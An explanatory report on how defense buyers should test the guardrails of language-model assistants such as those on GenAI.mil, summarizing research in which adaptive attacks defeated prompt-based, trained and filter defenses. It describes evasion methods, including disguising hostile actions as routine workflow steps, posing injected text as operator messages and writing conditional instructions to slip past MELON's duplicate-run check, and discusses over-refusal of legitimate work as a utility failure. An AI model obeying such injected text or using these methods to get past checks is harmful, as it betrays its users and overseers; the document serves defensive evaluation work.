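# Adaptive attacks on the guardrails of language models bought for defense use

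## Guarded language models in defense use

A large language model is a program that produces words likely to follow the text it is given. Its developers train it further until its output is usually a useful answer. The ability that lets it write a supply memo also lets it write bomb-making instructions or pass a personnel file to a stranger, so suppliers add guardrails, meaning any measures meant to stop forbidden outputs or actions. The people who try to defeat a defense ministry's guardrails may include foreign intelligence services with time, money and skilled staff. Before the ministry puts a system into use, it has to find out whether the guardrails can withstand attackers who have studied them.

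### What defense buyers get

GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's internal site for commercial language models, is a good example of what defense ministries now buy. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name.) The site opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government (War Department, 2025). On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI. By then, MeriTalk reported, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million people had used the site. Less than four weeks later, Graham (2026) reported a senior official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week. Either the new products drew in some 300,000 people in that time or the department counts users in more than one way. In either case, a weakness in one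 of these products would affect a great many people.

Most of the work is ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summaries of policy documents, drafts of contracting material and compliance checklists. From the start, Gemini for Government also offered retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to what the model reads, and it could draw on Google Search. Staff can also build agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in several steps with software tools. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) said they had built 100,000 of them by April 2026. In June the department moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the site. Andrew Mapes, deputy head of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said in MeriTalk's *DOD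 Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) that the purpose was to bring the models to data the department already holds, including repositories that users could not search well before. (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the office's change of name to 13 November 2026.) Each connection makes the assistant more useful but also gives an attacker another place to leave text that it will read.

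All three products are cleared at Impact Level 5 to handle controlled unclassified information, which the government does not classify but must still protect, such as personnel records and some technical drawings. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes this as the highest authorization for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. The authorization covers how the data is hosted, not whether a hostile sentence in a supplier's email can make the assistant send that data out. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT Mil won approval after months of security testing, which could mean inspecting the servers, attacking the model, or both. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the department's chief AI officer told an audience in summer 2026 that GenAI.mil would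 move to higher classification levels, which may raise the stakes.

OpenAI says its safeguards operate "at the model and platform level" and support "all lawful uses". A planner may have a lawful reason to ask about explosives or the weak points of a bridge, and a guardrail that refuses such a question has failed to support a lawful use. Testers therefore measure both the system's resistance to attack and its utility, the share of legitimate tasks it still completes.

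Press reports also use the word "guardrail" for contract terms that restrict how a customer may use a model. Anthropic's model Claude was to join GenAI.mil too, until the company insisted on terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in lethal autonomous weapons. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused those terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and that an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026. A technical guardrail, by contrast, is part of the product and can fail regardless of the contract.

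### One request, step by step

A tester examines the guarded system, meaning the whole product with its base model, guardrails, tools, data connections and user interface. For example, an officer might ask a hypothetical assistant in a logistics office to find this week's emails from the pump supplier, report the new delivery date and enter it in the office's tracker.

1. The interface joins the officer's words to a system prompt, a standing text in which the supplier and the department set out the assistant's job and what it must not do.
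2. An input filter, often a small separate model, scores the request. Had the score passed a set threshold, the officer would have seen a refusal. This request goes through.
3. The main model receives everything as one run of text and produces a tool call, a short structured line that names a function (search the mailbox) and its settings (this supplier, this week).
4. Ordinary software carries out the call. It can first check whether the officer's account has the right to open that mailbox. It then pastes the mails into the model's input.
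5. The model continues from this longer text and produces another tool call, and the software writes the date into the tracker.
6. The model drafts an answer, and an output filter scores the draft before the officer sees it.

Text from outsiders reaches the model when the software pastes in the emails. The model has no separate channel for data, so the supplier's email arrives in the same run of text as the officer's order. Only the model's training and the surrounding wording distinguish the order from the material to summarize. The input filter in this arrangement does not check the emails, because it runs before the search. Some products also scan retrieved material, and a tester should ask whether the one under test does. The output filter scores the draft answer only after the software has changed the tracker. If the tool had been one that sends email, the email would already have gone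 out.

### Four kinds of guardrail

*Prompting* places protective wording in the model's input. In the logistics office, this might be a line in the system prompt that tells the assistant never to send mail outside the department. The method dates from the first commercial chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers in the days of GPT-3.5 added short notes that switched web browsing off, and how attackers soon learned to write notes that switched it on again. Later, more careful versions include prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the request comes last in the input.

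*Training* changes the model itself. Developers collect attacks, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it tends to give that response. For the logistics assistant, they might use thousands of emails containing hidden orders, each paired with a summary that ignores the order. This approach assumes that a model trained on varied attacks will also resist attacks that were not in its training material. To establish this, a supplier needs to test the model with attacks that don't resemble that material.

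*Filtering* uses a separate program to check the main model's inputs or outputs. The program may be a model that scores drafts for weapons instructions, or a simple rule that blocks any answer containing a string in the format of a Social Security number. A filter is convenient for suppliers because they can replace it without retraining the main model. It also gives the attacker a second target, and the same text has to get past both the main model and the filter.

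*Limits in code* are rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model produces. The mail tool might accept only addresses inside the department, or the tracker might wait for the officer to press a confirmation button. An attacker cannot get past an address check by rewording a prompt. But such rules can express only some restrictions. An address check cannot stop a false delivery date in a summary or a harmful answer to the officer's own question, because the harm is in the text and no tool is involved.

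A buyer needs to know which of these measures a product contains. Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025 to cover purchases of language models, gives some help. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a vendor that did not develop the model itself may have to disclose its added controls, among them "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". The list covers prompting, training and filtering but not limits in code. The memorandum addresses truthfulness and political neutrality, not attacks, and it exempts national security systems. A defense program office that wants a full inventory of guardrails should ask for it in its own solicitation.

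### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the system by wording the input so that the model does what its rules forbid. The people harmed are usually outside the conversation, such as the public when a user obtains a recipe for a poison. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against the user. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction and add that injections typically attack confidentiality or integrity by leaking private data, altering files or sending emails the user did not authorize.

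The difference matters in a ministry because the two attacks require different access. A person needs an account to jailbreak GenAI.mil, so the attacker is either an insider or someone who has stolen an insider's credentials. An attacker needs only the office's mail address to attack the hypothetical logistics assistant by injection. If a product uses web search, a web page in the results might be enough. Account logs and the threat of discipline may deter an employee from jailbreaking, but they don't deter a stranger abroad who never logs in. An input filter that checks only what the user types also misses injected text from outside.

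Some cases look mixed. An officer might paste a contractor's document containing a hidden instruction into the chat window. This is still a prompt injection, even though the officer supplied the text, because someone else wrote the hostile words and the officer's own office stands to lose. The same applies to an agent containing malicious instructions that a colleague built and shared. Because staff have built so many agents on one platform, a tester should not assume that every injection comes from outside the department.

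### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest test of a guardrail uses a fixed attack set, a list of attack texts written before the test and not changed in response to the guardrail. It takes few resources to run, gives every product the same test, and helps catch old faults that return after an update. However, the texts were written against other systems, and a supplier may have trained its model on the same published examples or close variants of them. In that case, a low rate of successful attacks shows only that the product stops those texts.

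An adaptive attack is tailored to the guardrail under test. For example, a tester sends a logistics assistant an email containing a hidden instruction, sees that the filter blocked it, guesses what triggered the filter, then rewrites the email and tries again. Software can repeat this process thousands of times. Computer security has long assumed that attackers adapt in this way and know how the defense works. This assumption suits a defense ministry because its opponents may buy the same commercial product and practice on it for as long as they like.

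Research on image classifiers shows what happens when designers don't account for attackers who adapt to their defenses. About a decade ago, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier name the wrong object. Many of the defenses that followed looked strong against the attacks then in use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at one leading conference that year. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. This kept the standard attack from finding the pictures that fooled the classifier, but those pictures still existed. Attacks built to work around the spoiled gradient defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly. Designers then began to run adaptive attacks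 on their own defenses, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more whose designers had tried to test them this way. A supplier's statement that it ran adaptive attacks therefore doesn't establish that it ran them well.

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the image defenses, argue that language-model defenses are now evaluated less well than image defenses were ten years ago, and they support this by breaking twelve published ones. Buyers need to interpret the results with care, because the researchers gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A program office needs to know both. A guardrail that experts can break in two months may be good enough for an assistant that fills in travel forms but unacceptable for one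 that can release a shipment.

### What acceptance means

Acceptance is the government's decision that a delivered system meets its requirement, with or without restrictions on use. For example, an office could accept the logistics assistant for reading mail but not let it write to the tracker until the supplier has added a confirmation step. In US contracting, acceptance also legally acknowledges that the supplier has performed, and it narrows the government's remedies for faults found later.

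A laboratory deciding whether to release a new model asks whether it is fit to offer to customers in general. It usually judges by a policy it wrote itself, weighing harm to the public against usefulness and revenue. It may not know about the mailbox or tracker that a particular office will connect to the model. Its tests might show that the model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but not whether a forged email can change a delivery date. The laboratory may also have tuned its guardrails for the public, so that they block questions military staff are entitled to ask. An office can use the laboratory's results as evidence in an acceptance decision, but they cover the model alone, without the office's own tools connected.

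The standard also differs, because in acceptance testing the buyer sets it and can tie payment to it. M-26-04 calls for agencies to make its truthfulness and neutrality requirements material to payment and to support termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a failure. A program office could treat resistance to attack the same way, provided it states the requirement precisely enough for a tester to determine whether a product fails it.

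The product will also change after the acceptance decision. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department promised "additional features sequenced over time" when it launched ChatGPT Mil. A new feature may add a tool or data source, which creates a route for hostile text that no tester has tried. The decision therefore covers only the version that the testers attacked, with the connections it had at the time.

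## Stating what the guardrail must prevent, and against whom

If a solicitation required only that "the model shall resist attack," no tester could fail a product on that requirement. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant forward a staff list during a test. The supplier could reply that no real attacker would have known so much, that the testers tried too many times, or that the product resisted every other attempt, and the requirement would rule out none of these replies. The office and the supplier need to settle these points before the test, while neither knows whom the answers will favor.

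### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement fixes the forbidden outcome, the attacker, the access level, the attack budget and the legitimate work that must still succeed.

The office should describe the forbidden outcome as an event that leaves a record, such as a message in the outgoing mail log to an address outside the department. "The assistant is manipulated" is too vague, because two testers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it happened. Researchers often measure a substitute for the harmful event. In the evaluation of StruQ, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions placed in its data, an attack succeeds if the model prints a fixed phrase, and Nasr and colleagues kept that set-up when they attacked StruQ. This is a reasonable way to compare defenses, but a buyer can learn little from it about whether a staff list could be sent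 outside the department, because a limit in code might stop the email even if the model prints the phrase, and a model that never prints it might still obey an instruction that looks like ordinary office work.

The attack budget covers queries, computing, hours and people. Without one, testers can't tell when the test is over. The amounts needed vary widely by method. GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's internals, sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce an attack text of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sending that many queries through an account with a hypothetical cap of 2,000 prompts a day would take more than four months. Attackers with their own copy of the model have no cap, so the office can't set a sensible budget until it has decided on the access level.

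A product that refused everything would pass on all of these points, so the office also lists legitimate tasks and states what share of them the product must complete. The list should include tasks that look like forbidden ones, because those are the tasks an overly strict guardrail is most likely to refuse wrongly.

### An authorized user and an outsider

An authorized user sees each answer within seconds, so it is easy to change a word, try again and learn from the difference. But the system logs every prompt under the user's name, and ten refused requests for personnel files might bring a call from the security office. The relevant limit is the number of prompts a user can send before someone reacts. It depends more on the security office than on the product, and there is no limit if nobody reads the logs.

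An outsider's text sits in a mailbox, on a web page or on a captured laptop until an officer's request brings it into the model's input. The outsider doesn't choose that request and may not know its wording, so an email that works when the officer asks for a summary may fail when the officer asks for a draft reply. Testers therefore use scenarios that each pair one legitimate task with one attacker goal. Outsiders also learn little from failure. If no stolen file arrives, a filter may have caught the email, or nobody may have opened it.

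These handicaps are smaller than they look. Outsiders have no account to lose, and they can send the next email from a new address. Before they send anything, they can test their attacks on the commercial version of the model, which answers instantly. If a clerk copies out the system prompt for them, that removes much of the remaining handicap.

One requirement can't describe both attackers. If an office writes only "an attacker," it will probably get a test against whichever one the supplier finds easier to resist.

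### Three access levels

The access level is what the attacker can see of the model while working. Nasr and colleagues use three.

An attacker with *outputs only* access submits text and sees the finished reply. Every officer with an account has this access, and so does anyone abroad who buys the commercial version. A person who only writes to the office's mailbox has less, because the model's reply goes to the officer.

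With *scores visible*, the attacker also sees numbers behind the reply, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If a new wording makes a helpful answer a thousand times more likely, the model may still refuse, but the attacker can see that the change helped. Some suppliers return such numbers to software developers who connect to their models. Filters produce scores too. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users, had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see those scores. Presumably some administrators on the government's side could, and a disloyal one could have reworded prompts until the score fell.

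With *internals visible*, the attacker has the model's design and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate gradients. The supplier's engineers have this access, as would a thief who copied the files, and everyone has it if the developer has published the weights. A supplier may build a defense product on such a model and keep its own additions private, such as further training, a system prompt and a filter. Attackers can then see the internals of the base model but only the outputs of the finished product. They can develop an attack on their own copy of the base model and try it on the product, where it may fail because the extra training changed the model. The program office should ask which base model the supplier used and state the access level for each component separately.

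Hiding a model's internals gives less protection than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior in ways the gradient doesn't predict. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, some of which need no gradients. A supplier can therefore keep its weights secret and still have its guardrail seriously tested.

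### Why assume an attacker who knows the design

An office may have a fair idea of who its attackers are without knowing what they have learned. The usual assumption is that they know the design and have ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, for this assumption. The argument, applied to a guarded system, goes roughly as follows.

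1. Determined attackers will learn the design. The supplier's engineers, the testers and the department's own users each know part of it, and a commercial supplier sells much the same guardrail to other customers.
2. The office can't quickly replace a guardrail that attackers have understood. Changing a stolen password takes a minute. A trained refusal is part of the model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software but has to train a new one to take its place.
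3. Computing is for sale. Attackers who lack it can rent it, and foreign intelligence services don't lack it.
4. When a weak attacker fails, there are two possible explanations, a strong guardrail or a poor attack, and the result doesn't distinguish between them.
5. A strong attacker can do anything a weak one can. A guardrail that withstands every attack open to the strong attacker therefore withstands the weak one too, while the reverse doesn't follow.

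It follows that the test should use an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing.

I would put the most weight on the fourth premise, which holds even if the design never leaks.

 

The claim that replacement is slow is weaker for filters, because they are separate programs. Strong attackers can do whatever weak ones can, but testers with the same abilities don't always try the weaker attacks. A team with access to the model's internals may spend three weeks on gradient-based attacks and never test a polite email that asks for the file.

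"Ample" computing power is still finite. Nasr and colleagues accept defenses that are secure because breaking them would take more computing than anyone could muster, as with good encryption. They don't extend this to a guardrail that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in 24 hours. An office still has to specify how much computing the guardrail must withstand, and it should set that amount above what its likely attackers would use.

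### The objection from closed networks

Many defense systems run on networks that outsiders can't reach. The department has vetted every user, the software logs every prompt, and nobody can send 256,000 queries unnoticed. One objection is that an attacker with full knowledge and a computing cluster doesn't exist on such a network, so testing against one wastes money. The objection adds that such testing may lead the office to reject a useful product, or push the supplier to add refusals that get in the way of work.

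For jailbreaks, an office can reasonably assume that the authorized user has a small budget and sees only outputs, as long as the controls it relies on actually restrain that user. The monitor in Claude Gov recorded risk scores but could not block anything, so it could restrain a user only if someone in the government read the scores and acted on them.

The objection mostly fails for prompt injection, because a closed network still takes in documents written by outsiders. Intelligence staff want a model to read captured files, intercepted mail and foreign web pages, and vetting the officer who opens a file doesn't remove an attack hidden in it. An attacker can prepare the document outside the network, with as much time and computing power as they can afford, and needs to get it inside only once.

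A closed network limits what an attacker can gain. If the assistant can't send anything out, an attacker can't easily use a hidden instruction to steal data, but can still use one to put a false grid reference in a summary. An office with such a network has good reason to shorten its list of forbidden outcomes, but much less reason to assume that an outside attacker is weaker.

### Which refusals the buyer wants

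The buyer has to decide which requests the model should refuse before listing the work it must still allow. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic have been litigating a version of this question, and the court record shows that people easily confuse limits written into a contract with limits built into a model.

The commercial version of Claude had three layers of protection, according to the California court. Anthropic trained the model to follow human values and intentions, ran safeguards that could detect harmful use and sometimes step in, and made customers agree to a usage policy. The policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the department wanted both bans removed. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't see what the department's staff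 typed. A tester can therefore attack the trained refusals but not the policy.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which have since produced opposite results.

One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under that law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. After that ruling, TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* described the designation as "recently overturned", but only one of the two designations had been overturned.

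The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling that upheld the designation, the D.C. Circuit ruled only on this law and split two to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

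On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse thought it likely to take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion stands until it does. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A program office should still ask whether any part of a guarded system, including the filters, runs on Claude.

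The two courts also read the same refusals differently. In 2025 Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals of government users' requests in the department's favor, as a reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed. The California court noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. A tester would call this a utility failure, and running fifty of the agency's own questions through the version it was about to use would probably have caught it.

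Testing is a less complete answer to the appeals court majority's larger worry, that Anthropic could train its contract terms into the model and a critical defense system might then "fail to engage". A test can reveal such a refusal only if it includes the right task. But the government and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before use, and the California court noted that the department never explained in its record why this would be insufficient. An office that shares the worry can require the supplier to disclose every trained refusal it knows of and can repeat the test for each new model.

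Other suppliers have avoided the quarrel. TechRadar reports that Google and OpenAI let the department use their models for "any lawful government purpose". That term settles who decides how the department uses a model, but a tester can learn very little from it about what the guardrail must prevent. An officer who asks for the home addresses of everyone in a unit may be planning an evacuation or selling the list, and the prompt could be the same in both cases.

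The department still wants models to have safeguards. Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose memorandum made the case against Anthropic, said in June 2026 that AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about the weaponization potential of their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). The department can consistently want a supplier to keep hostile users away from a model while rejecting the supplier's limits on its own use. But a guardrail works from the text of a request and cannot detect the user's allegiance, so the supplier needs to know which requests to block.

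The office should therefore write two lists of its own, one of requests the product must refuse and one of requests it must answer, and have a lawyer check both. People can argue productively about forty written requests, but not about the word "lawful". The tester shouldn't fault the supplier for either answering or refusing a request that is on neither list.

### A staff assistant with 80 scenarios

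As an example, suppose a headquarters office is buying a staff assistant for its unclassified network. The office, the product and the numbers that follow are invented. The assistant reads the office's mail and shared documents and can send mail. Its supplier has not published the model's weights. Its guardrails are protective wording in the system prompt, extra training against injections, and a filter that scores both the officer's prompts and any text the assistant retrieves. No rule in code restricts whom the assistant may write to.

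The testers choose 16 ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the week's mail or drafting a reply to a contractor. They also choose five goals for an outsider:

- sending the contents of a mailbox to an outside address
- sending a personnel file to an outside address
- sending a colleague a false order in the officer's name
- putting a wrong date in a summary
- placing a link to the attacker's web page in an answer

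Pairing every task with every goal gives 80 scenarios. An attacker who is an authorized user asks for the forbidden thing directly, so the office does not need pairs for this case and instead writes a separate requirement based on its list of requests to refuse.

| Part | Outsider | Authorized user |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | Any of the five goals, confirmed in the mail log or the assistant's answer | A usable answer to a request on the must-refuse list |
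| Attacker | Has no account; places text in mail or documents | Has one account, with every prompt logged |
| Access level | Knows the system prompt and filter design; sees outputs and filter scores | Sees outputs only |
| Attack budget | 500 attempts per scenario; four testers for three weeks; 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time | 200 prompts over five working days |
| Legitimate work | At least 90 of 100 listed tasks completed | The same 100 tasks |

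For the outsider, the requirement reads, "The attacker has no account but knows the system prompt and the filter design, and can see outputs and filter scores. With up to 500 attempts per scenario and the listed staff and computing, the attacker shall reach the assigned goal in no more than 5 percent of the 80 scenarios. With the same guardrails switched on, the assistant shall complete at least 90 of the 100 listed tasks."

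The testers see the assistant's outputs, which a real outsider wouldn't, to make up for not having the months an outsider could spend practicing on the supplier's commercial product. They also get the filter's scores because an insider might leak them. The limit of 200 prompts for the authorized user is based on the office reviewing its logs every week, and would no longer be realistic if those reviews stopped.

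The 5 percent limit allows four lost scenarios out of 80. The office might reasonably accept that for a misplaced link but not for a personnel file. If so, it should set a separate limit for each goal. It also has to say whether the limit applies to the test results or to the rate it can expect in use, since the true rate could be noticeably higher than 5 percent even if the testers record only four losses in 80.

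Ten of the 100 legitimate tasks are meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. One is to give the safe storage distances for artillery shells, and another is to summarize a security bulletin that quotes a phishing email word for word. Because the pass mark is 90, an assistant could refuse all ten and still pass, so the office also requires it to complete at least eight of them.

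## Reading a supplier's near-zero attack rate

Suppose the supplier of the headquarters office's staff assistant reports that only 0.4 percent of 5,000 attacks got past its guardrails. (Both the assistant and the figure are invented.) Even if the figure is accurate, the office might learn very little from it about whether the assistant meets the office's requirement, which allows an informed outsider 500 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. Perhaps nobody revised the attacks after they failed, or the model would have resisted nearly all of them without guardrails.

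Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The study was released in October 2025 and later accepted at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference. The symposium's program lists authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside academics (USENIX, 2026). Google and OpenAI supply two of the three products on GenAI.mil, so both employ people who know how to run this kind of test. A program office can ask either company whether it ran such a test on the product the office is buying.

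### A loop of four steps

All the attack methods in the study repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the guarded system responds, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch.

A useful score for an attack gives credit for partial progress. If an attacker scored each email to the staff assistant only by whether a personnel file leaked, almost every early email would score zero. The attacker then couldn't tell an email that the filter blocked at once from one that led the assistant to open the file and then stop.

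The gradient method, in this case GCG, estimates which token swaps would most raise the probability of a forbidden answer, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense.

In the reinforcement-learning method, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favor attacks that scored well. The researchers chose an attacking model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense. In each round, the model sent a text and received the reply and a score. Each session had five rounds, and the model ran 32 sessions for each sample. Against a defense called Data Sentinel, it made almost no progress at first, so a tester who stopped early would have reported that the defense was strong. The model then found a few texts that partly worked and refined them quickly.

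The search method requires no training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary commercial model, reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new attempts. Another model grades each result from 1 to 10, and Gemini receives the grade along with the target's response. The software keeps good attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon. The researchers allowed 800 queries per scenario, though the search usually leveled off after 100 to 200.

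People followed the same loop by hand in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed a text, watched the model's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. Together they beat every challenge.

### Defenses made of wording

The researchers tested eight of the twelve defenses in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses software tools to handle mail, calendars and chat. The attacker's text is placed in the material the model reads. AgentDojo includes a fixed attack, a template that presents the attacker's order as an important instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model and no added guardrail, this template achieved the attacker's goal in 30 percent of scenarios, while the search attack achieved it in all of them.

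Spotlighting marks all outside material, for example with unusual characters, and tells the model not to obey it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded in 28 percent of scenarios against Spotlighting and 21 percent against Prompt Sandwiching, so neither guardrail did much even against that attack. The search attack succeeded in 99 and 95 percent, respectively. The successful texts usually presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's request required, such as logging a query before showing a list of names, rather than telling the model to drop the request. Repeating the request doesn't help much when the model takes the hostile step to be part of it.

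Robust prompt optimization (RPO) guards against jailbreaks by attaching a short string to every prompt. Its designers use a computer search to find a string that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues broke RPO with both gradients and reinforcement learning, using harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench. RPO is vulnerable because its designers must settle on a string before the product ships, and an attacker can then run a similar search with that string in place.

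### Defenses trained into the model

Circuit Breakers, another defense against jailbreaks, trains the model to divert the internal patterns that precede harmful answers, so that the answer breaks down before it reaches the user. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it on every HarmBench request the researchers tried.

StruQ puts data in a separate, labeled part of the input and trains the model to ignore orders there. The attack also succeeded in every case against StruQ, mostly by making the data look like a message from the system's operator. Training had taught the model to distrust the kinds of orders it had seen in data, but these appeared to come from elsewhere.

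MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections, so a buyer can compare it with the original model. Its designers had reported a 2 percent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attack. In the researchers' own sample, the fixed attack succeeded in 35 percent of scenarios against plain Llama and 5 percent against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack succeeded in 100 percent against Llama and 96 percent against MetaSecAlign. The fixed-attack results alone therefore overstate the protection the training provides, though it did make attackers work somewhat harder, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

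Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did little. Classifiers gained real resistance only when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then only to the kinds of attack they had generated. A supplier who says its model "has been trained against prompt injection" should be able to explain which of these methods it used.

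### Filters

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Their developers trained them on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published the design of Model Armor, its commercial filter.

With Gemini again behind the filter, the search attack succeeded in 90 percent of scenarios against Protect AI and Model Armor, and in 94 percent against PromptGuard. PIGuard did better, at 71 percent. The attackers could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, so they could tell when rewording a text made it look more innocent. Under the headquarters office's requirement, its outsider gets the same information.

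The filters failed because the successful attack texts didn't look hostile out of context. One told the assistant that company policy required it to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch that sentence would also block a lot of real office mail, and some of these filters already interfered with legitimate tasks. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem either, but they still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

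### Filters that keep a secret

Two of the defenses look for injections by running a hidden check, on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know what the check is.

Data Sentinel first passes the outside material to a detector model, along with an order to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the detector fails to repeat the word, something in the material has presumably diverted it, and the software rejects the material. The designers had reported almost no misses, even against GCG and some attacks they had adapted by hand. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the harder goal of passing the check while also switching the main model from one task to another, such as from judging the mood of a message to detecting spam. The attacker passed the check in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense.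 The successful texts still looked like the original task but changed what its labels meant.

MELON runs each job twice, once with the user's real request and once with an instruction to summarize the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call must have come from the material, and MELON blocks it. Even without information about how MELON works, the search attack succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, because some texts happened to trigger the tool call only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacking model that information, which MELON's designers had already published, it began writing texts that asked for the action only if the job was not a summary, and the success rate rose 19 points to 95 percent.

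### The same guardrails on other models

The researchers repeated the AgentDojo tests on four base models. Each cell below gives the percentage of scenarios in which the fixed attack succeeded, then the percentage in which the search attack succeeded.

| Added guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 100 | 5 / 96 |
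| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 | 28 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 | 25 / 100 | 4 / 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 31 / 94 | 6 / 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 | 1 / 61 | 0 / 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 | 35 / 99 | 4 / 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 | 33 / 82 | 4 / 82 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 23 / 95 | 0 / 84 |

The GPT-5 Mini results should worry a buyer most. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with any of the guardrails tested or with none. The search attack succeeded against the model without a guardrail in 75 percent of scenarios, a weakness the fixed attack did not reveal. A supplier could put PromptGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini and truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero, even though the search attack succeeded against that combination just as often as against the model alone.

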